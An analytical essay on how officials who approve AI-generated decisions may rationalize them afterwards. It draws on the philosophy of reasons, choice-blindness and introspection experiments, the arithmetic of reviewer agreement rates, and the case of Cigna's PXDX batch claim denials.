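# Post hoc rationalization when humans sign off on AI-generated decisions

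## What a signature on an AI-generated decision claims

Many organisations let an AI system recommend a decision, such as refusing a loan or enrolling a patient in a trial, on condition that a named person (the signatory) approves it. The signatory then approves, modifies or rejects the recommendation, as *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) describes for clinical trials. Approval turns the recommendation into a decision, and the person affected receives reasons for it under the signatory's name. Any such arrangement risks post hoc rationalization, in which someone composes a justification after the outcome is settled and then presents it as what led to that outcome. Here the AI system drafts the outcome before the signatory has thought about the case.

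Suppose software compares a benefits claim with bank records and recommends refusal. An officer approves the recommendation and signs a letter telling the claimant that he had undeclared income. The file does contain such income, a monthly credit of £600 that is not on the claim form. By signing, the officer asserts that there are good grounds for the refusal. She also asserts, or the claimant will certainly take her to assert, that she refused on those grounds. A bank statement can show that the grounds are good, but not that she refused because of them.

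### Justifying and motivating reasons

Philosophers have a standard distinction between two kinds of reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) defines a normative, or justifying, reason as a consideration that counts in favour of an action, and a motivating reason as one for which somebody acts. The same consideration can be both. That a sugar tax will reduce child obesity is a reason for a finance minister to introduce it, and may be her reason for doing so. But a corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because her husband owns a company that makes low-sugar drinks. Good reasons would still support the tax, but they would not be her reasons for introducing it.

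Undeclared income is a justifying reason for the refusal regardless of what the officer was thinking. It is her motivating reason only if she signed because of it. The two can differ even if she is honest. The encyclopedia points out that a person can believe she has two reasons for an action and act on only one of them, so the officer may know about the income, think it a sound ground for refusal, and still have signed because the software recommended it. Her being able to state the ground correctly therefore doesn't show that it was why she signed.

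A person's real motive for an act may not justify it. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, describe a man who gives blood because he wants a free test for a disease he fears he has. His reason explains the donation but does not justify it, since his doctor could have tested him without any risk to other people. Similarly, an officer's wish to clear her backlog by Friday can explain why she signs a decision, but it does not justify signing it.

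Something can influence a person's decision without being one of their reasons for it. Jealousy helps explain why Othello kills Desdemona, but his reason is her supposed infidelity. If a recommendation in red type at the top of the screen made the officer less careful, the red type helps explain why she signed, even though she never weighed it and could not honestly list it as a reason.

### Rationalization, confabulation and pretext

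In rational action, a person works out what to do from their beliefs and desires. *Rationalization is rational* (Cushman, 2020) describes rationalization as the reverse, in which a person acts first and then concocts the beliefs and desires that would have made the action rational. In one example, someone shoots a man and concludes from this that the man was a threat. The officer likewise clicks "approve" before she opens the file to see what the letter should say and finds the £600.

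Cushman adds that people often come to hold the beliefs they invent to explain their actions, and he thinks this is useful on the whole. Habits and instincts can carry information that conscious reasoning lacks, and inventing a reason for a habitual action is a way to extract it. Similarly, an officer in the benefits office who looks for the ground after approving a claim may learn what the software had responded to. That may help her judge the next claim better, but it was not her reason for signing this one.

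Looking for reasons after reaching a conclusion is not always a fault, either. *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought* (Schwitzgebel and Ellis, 2016) reserves the word "rationalization" for cases in which a distorting factor, something that is not good evidence for the conclusion, makes a person favour it and then biases the search for support. A software recommendation may or may not be such a factor. If the software is accurate, its output is some evidence that the claim should fail, and deference (accepting an output out of trust in its source, without judging the merits of the case) might be a good reason to sign. But the letter cites the income, not the software's accuracy. If the officer presents the income as what led her to refuse, the letter misdescribes her decision even if her trust in the software was sensible.

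Schwitzgebel and Ellis also require a minimum of sincerity for rationalization, and Summers (2017), in *Post hoc ergo propter hoc*, likewise treats it as sincere. The broader definition at the start of this section leaves open whether the officer is sincere, so this section also uses the terms "confabulation" and "pretext". The officer confabulates if she cites the income because she sincerely but wrongly believes that it influenced her decision. Her stated reason is a pretext if she knows that she approved the recommendation without reading it and cites the income to hide this.

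Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, prefers to call a confabulated explanation "ill-grounded" rather than "false", because a person with no access to the causes of her choice may still name the right one by luck. She distinguishes confabulation from similar cases using a well-known experiment in which shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings and tended to take the pair on the right. Three hypothetical shoppers all say they chose the brightest pair. Sylvia chose her pair because she thought it was the brightest. Her belief is false, but her account of her choice is accurate. Roberto responded to the position of the stockings but sincerely cites their brightness, so he confabulates. Swati also responded to position, but she takes the question "why?" as a request for a good reason and gives one.

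All three have counterparts in the benefits office. One officer mistakes a loan repayment for income and refuses the claim because of it. She is wrong about the claimant but correct about why she refused. Another accepts the recommendation and sincerely but mistakenly remembers being struck by the £600. A third takes the box marked "reasons for decision" to be for arguments that support the refusal, and fills it in accordingly. She has neither lied nor mistaken her own reasons, but the claimant cannot know whether she wrote down those reasons or only arguments for the refusal. Finding out how often people are in Roberto's position requires experiments, such as those on choice blindness, in which people defend an outcome without reporting that it was not the one they chose.

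### A counterfactual test

Babic and colleagues use "causal reason" for the actual reason without which the agent would not have acted. This suggests asking whether the officer would still have signed if the software had recommended refusal but she had found no undeclared income. If not, the income was her causal reason. If she would have signed anyway, and only a different recommendation would have changed her decision, the reason in her letter is a rationalization.

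The recommendation has to stay fixed because the software may itself have responded to the income. Without the £600 it might have recommended payment, and an officer who approves whatever appears on her screen would have approved payment. Her signatures would then vary with the claimants' incomes even though she had never looked at them. The officer's own belief about the income has to vary instead. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* makes the parallel point about Othello, who would not have killed Desdemona if he had not believed she was unfaithful.

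Two questions about the officer yield four possible patterns.

| Software recommends refusal, officer finds no income | Software recommends payment, officer finds income | What moved the officer |
|---|---|---|
| She does not refuse | She refuses | The income |
| She does not refuse | She does not refuse | The income and the recommendation together |
| She refuses | She does not refuse | The recommendation; the income in her letter is a rationalization |
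| She refuses | She refuses | Unsettled: either would have been enough |

The last row is the hard case because either the income or the recommendation alone would have produced the refusal. Removing either one leaves the outcome unchanged, so on a strict reading of the test neither influenced her, which cannot be right, since something did. The US Supreme Court faced the same difficulty in *Mt. Healthy v. Doyle* (1977), where a school board had dismissed an employee partly for conduct that the constitution protects. The Court required the employee to show that the protected conduct was a motivating factor. The board could then answer by showing, on the balance of the evidence, that it would have made the same decision without it. The Court accepted that a consideration can motivate a decision that would have gone the same way regardless. This is a sensible rule for allocating liability,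 but it does not establish what motivated the officer. That would require looking at what she opened and read, and whether she did so before or after she approved.

The test can also go wrong in easier cases. Schwitzgebel and Ellis propose a very similar one, but only as a diagnostic aid. It asks whether a person would have kept her conclusion if her stated justification had been unavailable. They note that even a strongly motivated reasoner may have to give up a conclusion if she can't find plausible support for it. Suppose the form can't be submitted with the reasons box empty. An officer who has decided to follow the software, but finds nothing in the file to write, may then withhold her signature. She passes the test even though she never weighed the income and only needed something to write in the box.

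Their companion test is whether the person would have found the justification sufficient without her prior preference. It reveals a difference that the second row of the table does not show. One officer opens only the files that the software flags, and judges those strictly. Another sees a single credit of £600, which could be a birthday present, and thinks it enough because the screen already shows "refuse". Neither officer would have refused without both the credit and the recommendation. Only the first officer applied a standard that she would defend in an unflagged case.

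### Four ways to the same letter

The officer could have arrived at her signature in any of these ways:

- She reads the file before she looks at the recommendation, decides to refuse, and finds that the software agrees.
- She sees the recommendation and its ground, opens the bank records, and confirms that the income is there and that the claim form omits it.
- She trusts the software, approves the refusal without judging the merits, and records that she did so.
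- She trusts the software, approves the refusal without judging the merits, and then searches the file and writes up the income as her own finding.

Each route can end in the sentence "We have refused your claim because you had undeclared income", and in the example the sentence is true every time. An officer who defers openly could say so in the letter, and then the claimant would know. But if a template generates the letter, her admission may stay in the case record, and an officer who hides her deference would also send a letter without one. Adding the date of the credit and the last digits of the account does not help the claimant tell the routes apart, because an officer can find both in the file before or after approving the decision.

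*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) makes the corresponding point about language models that offer explanations of human choices. A model that predicts a choice and then adds a persuasive story will do well in any evaluation that rewards plausibility, so doing well doesn't show that the story describes what led to the choice. Evidence of that must be something the model could not produce just by telling plausible stories. Likewise, an officer who approves a decision first and comes up with her reasons afterwards will pass any review of how well her letters read.

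The counterfactual test does better. It detects deference, but it can't distinguish an officer who defers openly from one who hides it, because under both questions in the table each follows the recommendation whatever the file contains. To call the letter a rationalization, we must also know that the officer presented the income as the reason for her decision.

Deference is distinct from automation bias and rubber-stamping, two terms that often appear with it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation instead of checking for oneself; *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) takes the idea from 1999 work by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick. Rubber-stamping is approving an output without any examination that could have led to its rejection. An officer who doesn't trust the software can still rubber-stamp its output because she has no time to examine it. *LAAF* (2026), a framework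 for accountability in language-model applications, contrasts "ceremonial" review with review that questions the evidence. It reports repeated warnings in the literature that questioning gives way to ceremony when reviewers are overloaded or the output is fluent enough. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for cases where the reviewer lacks the practical capacity for independent judgment. In such cases, the fault may lie with whoever set up the reviewer's job.

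### What the claimant needs the reasons for

Perhaps none of this matters to the claimant as long as the refusal is right. Babic and colleagues defend a similar view of decisions made by opaque algorithms, arguing that the people subject to them are owed a justification. They point out that an appeal court reviews the reasons in a trial judge's opinion and does not ask what really drove the judge, whose motives may be hidden even from herself.

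To contest a refusal to pay, a claimant mostly needs a stated reason that he can answer. If the reason is "undeclared income", he can show that the £600 in question was a friend repaying a loan. If the office must then pay unless it has another good ground, the motive of the officer who signed the refusal hardly matters.

To correct an error, however, the claimant needs a faithful explanation, one that names the factors that produced the software's output. He also needs to know that the officer added only a written reason to that output. Suppose the software had confused him with another man of the same name, who has a job, and recommended refusal because of it. The officer approved the recommendation, then searched the file, found the £600 and cited it. The claimant disproves the £600, but the recommendation never depended on it. The false employment record remains and could cause another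 refusal when he reapplies.

He may also want someone to answer for the decision, and then the officer's motives are hard to ignore. Even Babic and colleagues make an exception for a judge who took a bribe. An officer who rubber-stamps a decision has not taken a bribe, but she cannot explain or reconsider a judgment she did not make. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that if a reviewer handles three hundred of a system's proposals a day, which leaves about a minute and a half for each in an eight-hour day, her approval does not move responsibility away from the organisation that deployed the system. The book borrows Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" to describe this reviewer, who is placed in the chain to absorb the blame for a failure without the authority or information to prevent it. It offers this view as a proposition, since no court has yet divided responsibility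 between the party on whose behalf an AI agent acts and the person who reviews the agent's proposals.

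## How well people can report why they chose

Bortolotti's three imaginary shoppers are based on a real stocking experiment, which Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). The experiment began a long dispute about whether people know their own reasons. Shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the identical pair on the far left by almost four to one, as Wu (2026) recounts in *Aligning to Illusions*, yet nobody named position as a factor. They talked about differences between the stockings instead.

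Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. When asked why they chose something, people work out an answer much as a bystander would, from common beliefs about what makes people do such things. People generally buy stockings for their quality, so a shopper cites quality. The answer may be right, but only because the common belief happens to fit the case. An officer could likewise attribute a refusal to undeclared income because she knows it leads to refusals, without remembering how she decided this one.

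Critics replied that the experiment tested the wrong thing. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller (1978) pointed out that an effect like that of position shows up only when many people are compared. A shopper who sees one row of stockings once cannot know that she would have passed over the same pair at the other end, so her silence about position is little evidence of whether she can follow her own thinking. In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can accurately report thoughts that pass through their attention during a task, especially if they speak them aloud at the time. When asked a general "why?" afterwards, people are more likely to theorise. On this view, the shoppers could not report position because they had never thought about it.

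Position then influences the choice without anyone weighing it, as the red type on the officer's screen does. Familiarity is another such influence. People like things more when they have seen them before, but they typically do not report this effect, according to *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, a paper on whether training can improve introspection.

A person can miss an influence of this kind and still give a true reason for her choice. Sylvia's account would still be accurate if the position of her pair had made it look brighter. To catch someone giving a reason that cannot have influenced her, an experimenter has to get her to explain a choice she did not make.

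### Explaining the wrong photograph

In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues used a card trick to ask people to explain choices they hadn't made. The experimenter showed a participant photographs of two women's faces, and the participant said which was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. Each participant saw 15 pairs, and on three of them the experimenter secretly handed over the other photograph (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2014, *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*). A participant who gave reasons for choosing the swapped photograph without objecting showed choice blindness.

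Participants objected at once to only 13% of the photograph swaps, and 70% still went unreported after participants had another chance to mention them at the end, according to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* (Sauerland, Sagana and colleagues, 2014). Some participants explained their choice by citing features that only the photograph in their hand showed, which could not explain why they had chosen the other one. Some cited features that the photograph in their hand lacked.

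Johansson's group also compared the reasons people gave for swapped faces with those they gave for faces they had chosen. According to Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, the group found no significant differences in content and suggested that people may confabulate in both cases. The null result is weak evidence for this, because anyone asked why a face is attractive will probably describe the face in front of them, so the two sets of reasons could look alike even if every reason for a real choice were true. The comparison shows only that a reader who has nothing but the reasons, like the claimant with his letter, would struggle to pick out the false ones.

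Taya and colleagues repeated the experiment on a computer with 32 people in Singapore and found a similar rate, with participants immediately reporting 27 of 160 swaps (16.9%). Seven of the twelve people who immediately reported a swap did not report a later one. But when asked in a questionnaire whether they had noticed any problems with the task, another twelve people mentioned the swaps, bringing the total to three-quarters of the participants.

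The swaps also affected how much people later liked the faces. After the task, Taya and colleagues asked participants to rate each face separately, then measured how far the chosen face outscored the rejected one, in standard deviations of the participant's own ratings. The gap was 0.68 when participants had only chosen, 0.91 when they had also explained their real choice, and 0.38 when they had explained a swapped one. Among the 25 people who rated the faces again about two weeks later, the three gaps were almost equal. Explaining an outcome seems to make people favour it for a while, but the explaining itself may not be the cause, because participants who gave reasons also looked at one of the faces for longer.

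Choosing between strangers' faces has no real consequences, and people might pay closer attention to a choice that does. Sauerland and colleagues tested this with 87 German pupils aged 11 to 16, who chose between pictures of items such as classroom chairs. The researchers told half of the pupils that the headmaster would use their answers to refurnish the school. When the computer then showed the wrong chair, 11.1% of these pupils noticed at once, compared with 9.5% of those who thought their choice had no consequences. More than half of each group reported the swap when asked about it later in a questionnaire. Believing that the choice counted made little difference here, but the stakes were much lower than in a decision about someone's benefits.

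### Arguing for the opposite opinion

Moral opinions ought to be harder to swap than preferences among faces, since people have usually thought about them before the experiment. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) gave a paper survey to 160 people walking through a park in Sweden. Participants rated twelve statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). About half rated general principles, and the rest rated issues then in the news, such as whether the state should monitor e-mail to fight crime and terrorism.

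The survey form was designed to reverse some of the participant's answers. A slip of paper lightly glued to the first page carried some of the statements. When the participant folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back and uncovered the opposite statements, but the ratings stayed in place. Someone who had strongly agreed that the state should be forbidden to monitor e-mail now appeared to strongly agree that it should be permitted to. The experimenter asked the participant to read three answers aloud, two of them reversed, checked each with a question such as "so you do agree that...?", and asked for an explanation.

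Participants caught 33.8% of the reversed principles and 48.6% of the reversed issues at once. Few said later that they had felt something was wrong, and 69% accepted at least one of their two reversals. Some of the opinions involved were strong. An unnoticed reversal moved a rating by 4.4 points on average, and participants missed nearly a third of the reversals even where they had given the strongest possible rating. Those who described their moral opinions as strong did no better than others. Politically active participants did better, but only on the current issues.

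Hall and colleagues then gave transcripts of the explanations to three raters who did not know the original answers, and asked them to place each speaker on the scale. The raters' estimates followed the reversed ratings closely, with a correlation of 0.71, compared with 0.59 for untouched answers. At least once, 53% of the participants argued unequivocally for the opposite of their own view.

The same laboratory later reversed people's political attitudes in a 2013 study, which Wu cites as showing that the reversals shifted voting intentions. The explanations people gave may therefore not have been simply false. Someone who argues for surveillance, finds the argument good and then votes accordingly has acquired a view, much as Cushman says people come to hold the beliefs they invent. But the person's claim that this view was the reason for the rating given a few minutes earlier is still false.

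### Judging answers written by AI

Wu applied the method to a task closer to reviewing AI output. Companies train language models partly on the judgments of human annotators, who choose the better of two answers. Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and had each of them read 20 pairs of AI-written responses side by side and select the better one in each pair. On half of the trials, a new page then showed a single response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. In four of these trials per person, 200 in all, the page showed the response that the participant had rejected.

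Participants pointed out 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. Thirty-nine of the 50 caught none of theirs. Their justifications for the swapped responses were no different in length or timing from those for real choices. The contents differed a good deal, however, and fell into four groups:

| What the justification contained | Number of swaps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that this was the wrong response | 18 (9%) | "This is not the answer I selected" |
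| Points that fit the response the participant had chosen | 69 (34.5%) | Praise for details about Columbus that only the chosen response gave |
| Points that fit the swapped response | 42 (21%) | "It provides a clear list of steps", which only the swapped response had |
| General praise that would fit either | 71 (35.5%) | "Good response. I like it" |

One participant compared two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star and preferred the one that mentioned the planet Venus. The next page showed the other explanation, which said that Lucifer is itself a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and sun. The participant praised this as specific and accurate information, though it was wrong and they had just rejected it.

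That is a clear case of confabulation, unless the participant had noticed the swap and kept quiet. But such cases make up only a fifth of the total, so the finding that 91% of swaps passed without comment does not mean that people invented their reasons 91% of the time. In more than a third of cases, they wrote something that fits their original choice, and they may have been reporting their true reasons without looking closely at the page. The general praise is consistent with any reason, or with never having had much of one.

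These numbers call for caution because they come from one small experiment by a single author. Language models sorted the justifications into the four groups. Wu had the classifications checked by hand, but a second round of model raters moved 13 cases out of the group that fitted the swapped response. The stakes were low, and many of the choices may have been close to random, since participants agreed with the existing labels for these pairs only 56.1% of the time. The page also hid the other response. Wu notes that professional annotation platforms often keep both in view, and an officer with the claimant's file open could likewise compare her decision with it.

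Wu also ran the test on fifteen language models, none of them among today's strongest, by telling each that it had preferred the response it had rejected. Nine almost always corrected the mistake, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. Some models relied on seeing their earlier reasoning to catch the mistake. When DeepSeek-R1 first gave its choice without its reasoning, it accepted 51.7% of false attributions, up from 1.5%.

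### Noticing and saying nothing

In all of these experiments, researchers infer what people notice from what they say. The experimenter never invites participants to report mistakes, since that would give the trick away, and a person may notice that the photograph is wrong but still explain it as their choice. Psychologists call this covert detection. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, looked for it with an eye tracker, because pupils widen when people are surprised. In their first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs, and in their second, 23 people chose between faces. Each participant saw eight swapped pictures, each for five seconds before having to explain the choice.

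Participants immediately reported 56% of the photograph swaps and 60% of the face swaps. Their pupils widened at both reported and unreported swaps. After revealing the trick, the experimenters handed out a sheet with all the pairs and asked which ones the computer had swapped. Participants correctly picked out 115 of the 138 photograph swaps they had not reported earlier, but only 20 of the 68 face swaps.

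Ten people in the photograph experiment reported none of the swaps. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight of the ten admitted making up reasons for pictures they had not chosen. Most of those who reported only some of the swaps said they had suspected they had pressed the wrong key. One participant was visibly surprised by the first two swaps, said something like "Huh? I did not choose that", and then gave reasons for the picture anyway.

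If this is right, many people in these experiments were not confabulating, because people who confabulate believe the reasons they give. Some resemble Swati, who takes "why?" as a request for a good reason and supplies one. Grassi and colleagues go further and say their results cast doubt on the general validity of choice blindness.

The sheet of pairs is the weaker part of their evidence. Participants filled it in after learning that swaps had occurred, so they could have inferred a swap if they preferred one picture but remembered explaining the other. Grassi and colleagues acknowledge that such inference may have played a part. Guessing alone can't explain the result with photographs, where participants wrongly picked fewer than one pair each on average. The poor result with faces doesn't show that participants had missed those swaps, because they also failed to pick out nearly half of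 the face swaps they had reported aloud, evidently because they remembered the faces poorly.

Pupil responses are harder to fake but also harder to interpret. An earlier team found that pupils widened at unreported swaps and took this as a sign of mental effort without awareness. The widening could also mean that people were aware of the swaps, and pupil size alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right. Grassi and colleagues favour awareness because their participants could also identify the swaps afterwards. However, few of their trials were of the kind that would test this best, in which people neither reported a swap nor identified it later. The widening in these trials was statistically significant in the experiment with faces but not in the one with photographs, which had only 16 usable trials of this kind.

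Hall and colleagues had anticipated the objection that participants might notice a reversal and keep quiet. They told participants that there was no time limit and that nobody would judge their opinions, and a person who spotted a reversal could say that she had ticked the wrong box. They also found it implausible that people who had knowingly kept quiet would act so surprised when the experimenter explained the trick. Sauerland and colleagues found no link between missing a swap and scoring high on a questionnaire about the need for approval. But a person who keeps quiet because she thinks she pressed the wrong key is not seeking approval, so such a questionnaire would miss most of the silence that Grassi and colleagues describe. Grassi and colleagues concede that their results may not fully apply to experiments with card tricks, where people may be persuaded that the altered answer was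 theirs.

Part of the gap between the 9% and 56% detection rates comes from how the studies counted detections. Grassi and colleagues counted a swap as detected if the participant's explanation clearly referred to the original picture. Wu counted a swap only if the participant said that the response was the wrong one. Under the looser rule, up to 87 of Wu's 200 swaps (43.5%) might count as detected. Nine of Wu's participants also objected to none of their swaps but described the trick in a questionnaire at the end.

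People can miss a change to a rating they gave and still remember roughly what the original was. Sagana and colleagues asked 88 people to rate how likeable 20 faces were on a ten-point scale, then showed them some of their ratings, three of them altered by three points, and asked for reasons. Participants objected to 40.5% of the altered ratings. When they were later told that some ratings were false and asked to recall their originals, they gave the altered number in only 2.7% of cases and came within one point of their own in 84.5%. Those who had missed an alteration did not remember significantly worse than those who had caught it, though recalled ratings did shift slightly towards the false ones.

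So a person can defend a rating that is not hers and still give her own a few minutes later. She may have noticed the difference and kept quiet, or she may never have compared the number on the screen with the one she remembered. Participants may also have forgotten their ratings and simply judged the faces again, which Sagana and colleagues could not completely rule out.

Better questions may help people report more of what they know about their choices. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (2013), Claire Petitmengin and colleagues had an interviewer guide people through a detailed account of how they had made a choice, and found that this made them more likely to notice when their choice had been swapped for another option. They took this as evidence that people can, with help, become aware of how they made a decision. But a long conversation about a choice will also fix it in memory,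 which would make a swap easier to spot even if the person had learned nothing new about her reasons.

### Accurate reports

Choice blindness experiments test whether people accept a false account of what they chose. They do not directly measure how accurate people are about a choice that nobody has tampered with. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. In two of their studies, participants made 100 choices between pairs of rental homes, using a table that listed nine attributes of each home, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. A third study used films.

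The method rests on a simple model of choice. Suppose that a person gives each attribute a weight *w* according to how much she cares about it, and that each home has a score *x* on each attribute. The value of a home to her is then

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ... + w₉x₉

and she picks the home with the higher value. If her weight for size is 0.75 and her weight for the kitchen is 0.20, a home that scores 0.9 on size and 0.1 on its kitchen is worth 0.695 to her. One that scores 0.4 and 0.9 is worth only 0.48, so she takes the larger home. An experimenter who sees enough of her choices can work backwards to the weights. Many people use shortcuts, such as looking at a single attribute, so Morris and colleagues also fitted models of those.

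Participants then reported how much they had cared about each attribute. The average correlation between the weights a person reported and the weights that best fitted their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 in the study of films. (A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 no relation.) Some of this accuracy was easy to achieve, since about half of the participants in the studies of homes had used only one attribute and just had to name it. Without the people who used only one attribute, the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. People were less good at describing how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% got this entirely right, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

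To address Nisbett and Wilson's likely objection that an outsider could have done as well, Morris and colleagues showed each decider's choices to another person and paid that observer for accuracy. The deciders' reports explained twice as much of the variation in the weights as the observers' did for homes, and five times as much for films. The study can't exclude the possibility that deciders had an advantage without looking inward, for example from already knowing that they hate small rooms. But people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, which counts against this explanation.

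The results surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the correlation for homes. The average guess was 0.44, and no one guessed higher than 0.80.

These were favourable conditions, though, because the table named every attribute and the instructions told participants at the outset to pay attention to how they were choosing. Participants had no motive to hide anything from themselves or the experimenter, as they might have if the attributes had included a tenant's ethnicity. Accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and questionnaires about self-reflection and insight did not predict who would do well. An officer's confidence in her account of why she chose would therefore be poor evidence that the account is accurate.

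The findings of Nisbett and Wilson and those of Morris and colleagues are easier to reconcile than their conclusions. Participants in the Morris study deliberately weighed the size of a home, while those in Nisbett and Wilson's were influenced by the position of the stockings without deliberately weighing it. People seem able to report the considerations they attended to, at least when these are few and explicit, but much less able to report influences they did not attend to.

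### From the laboratory to the signature

In a choice blindness experiment, a person makes a choice and then receives a false account of it, and the experimenter counts how often the person notices the mismatch. The officer, by contrast, sees the true outcome. If she approves it without having formed a view of the case, she has no earlier choice for it to conflict with, so there is no mismatch to notice. The rates of 9% and 13% are therefore not estimates of how often officers would accept a decision they disagree with.

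A closer comparison is forcing, a magic trick in which the performer steers a spectator to a particular card and the spectator reports having chosen freely, as Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) explain in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*. Here too, the sense of having chosen comes after the outcome. An approval screen can unintentionally have this effect if it records "refuse" as the officer's decision when she clicks and then asks for her reasons.

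People's ability to explain an outcome from the material in front of them does carry over to officers signing off on AI decisions, because it doesn't depend on having made a choice beforehand. The annotators who defended a swapped response found their reasons by reading it, and an officer can find the £600 by reading the file. Her reason may well be better than those given in the experiments, since benefit rules define the grounds for refusal and no such rules exist for judging strangers' faces. The experiments show that people can find reasons this way fluently and sometimes sincerely, but they don't show how often officers do it.

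An officer's training and the seriousness of her decision might make her more careful than a volunteer in a park, but the evidence is mixed. The pupils who thought they were furnishing their school did hardly better than the others. But Grassi and colleagues cite experiments in which people were much harder to fool about things they knew or cared about, including one in which children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate caught about 85% of the swaps. Familiarity with one kind of case may protect an officer more than a general sense that her work is important.

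The results of Morris and colleagues apply best to an officer who reads the file and weighs its contents before she decides. She can probably say afterwards that the income mattered and the claimant's late reply did not. If she consciously treated the recommendation as one more piece of evidence, she may also be able to say how far she relied on it. If the recommendation instead made her read the bank statement less charitably, it worked more like the position of the stockings, and she may not know it influenced her. Separate evidence is needed on whether people recognise an AI system's influence in such cases.

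Covert detection would mean that the officer knows what she thought, but her letters would still misreport it. Suppose she reads the file, thinks that the £600 looks like a birthday present, and then sees that the software recommends refusal. She assumes that she has missed something, or that officers are not supposed to question the software, so she signs and gives the reason as "undeclared income". She would tell a colleague what she really thought if asked, but the record contains only what she wrote. Wu makes the same point about annotators. A platform stores which response a person preferred, so someone who notices a swap and keeps quiet leaves the same wrong entry as someone who never noticed. The claimant would receive the same letter in either case, and would have to appeal against a finding that the officer herself had doubted.

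## How closely reviewers check AI recommendations

An officer who approves an AI-recommended refusal without reading the file hasn't formed her own view of the case, so she has to come up with reasons afterwards. How often this happens depends partly on her character but largely on her job: how many cases she gets, how long she has for each, whether she can open the file, what her managers measure, and how much extra work disagreeing creates for her.

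### What an agreement rate shows

How often reviewers agree with the software is the easiest thing to measure about them, because the system logs every approval and rejection. Suppose the benefits software is right in 95 of every 100 cases. An officer who catches four of the five errors and rejects nothing else agrees with it 96 times. A colleague who approves everything without checking agrees 100 times, only four percentage points more than this very good reviewer.

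A third officer also reads nothing, but she rejects four cases in every hundred at random so that she doesn't look idle. Her agreement rate is 96%, the same as the careful officer's. If every rejection reverses the software's decision, the three officers compare as follows.

| Officer | Agrees with the software | Errors caught, out of 5 | Correct decisions, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every file and catches four errors in five | 96 | 4 | 99 |
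| Approves everything | 100 | 0 | 95 |
| Rejects four cases at random | 96 | 0.2 on average | 91.4 on average |

In general, let *p* be the share of outputs that are right, *c* the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects, and *f* the share of right outputs that she rejects. Then

agreement rate = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − c)

A claimant who received a wrong output cares how often reviewers catch wrong outputs. If 95% of the AI's outputs are correct, this catch rate can change the overall agreement rate by at most five percentage points, and a small change in how often reviewers reject correct outputs can hide even that. Measuring the catch rate requires knowing which outputs were wrong and checking what reviewers did with them. One way to do this is to plant known errors among the real cases.

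Reviewers can't catch more errors than the number of outputs they reject, so the agreement rate puts an upper limit on how many errors they caught. If they reject 1% of outputs and an independent audit finds that 5% were wrong, they caught at most a fifth of the errors. Without the audit, the 1% could mean either that the software makes very few errors or that reviewers aren't reading its outputs.

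### Cigna's batch denials

Time records alone can sometimes show how closely reviewers checked a recommendation. In 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna refused claims through a system known internally as PXDX, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". The system was more than a decade old and much simpler than current AI. It compared each claim with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for each diagnosis, and flagged any mismatch. Company doctors called medical directors then signed the denials in batches.

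Internal records showed these doctors denying more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February, which would have taken her about 40 hours at the average speed. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that denying 50 claims took ten seconds. Because the doctors submitted claims in batches, any individual claim may have received less than 1.2 seconds of attention.

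More time would not have helped the doctors much. Former employees said that medical directors did not see patient records when they used PXDX, so nothing in those records could have changed the outcome at this stage. Two former Cigna doctors complained that the claims lacked even the patient's race and gender. A doctor could have checked only whether the procedure matched the diagnosis, which the software had already checked.

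Yet Cigna's refusal letters gave a medical reason. Cigna told Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, that it would not pay $350 for a blood test because the test was not "medically necessary". The medical director who signed the letter did not have his file, and denied about 60,000 claims in a single month. The test had found the vitamin D deficiency that van Terheyden's own doctor suspected. When he appealed, a second medical director, who did have the file, upheld the refusal, saying that it showed no earlier deficiency, a reason that would count against anyone's first test. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor found it justified, and Cigna paid.

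Cigna designed the process to be fast. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, which a nurse screens and a doctor reviews, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small claims than to review them. Signing off on denials in batches made it cheap to refuse these claims. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who led the work, told the reporters that reviewing each rejection manually would be an "administrative hassle" and would require many more doctors. Medical directors received a monthly scorecard of how many PXDX cases they had cleared. In one document, Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal.

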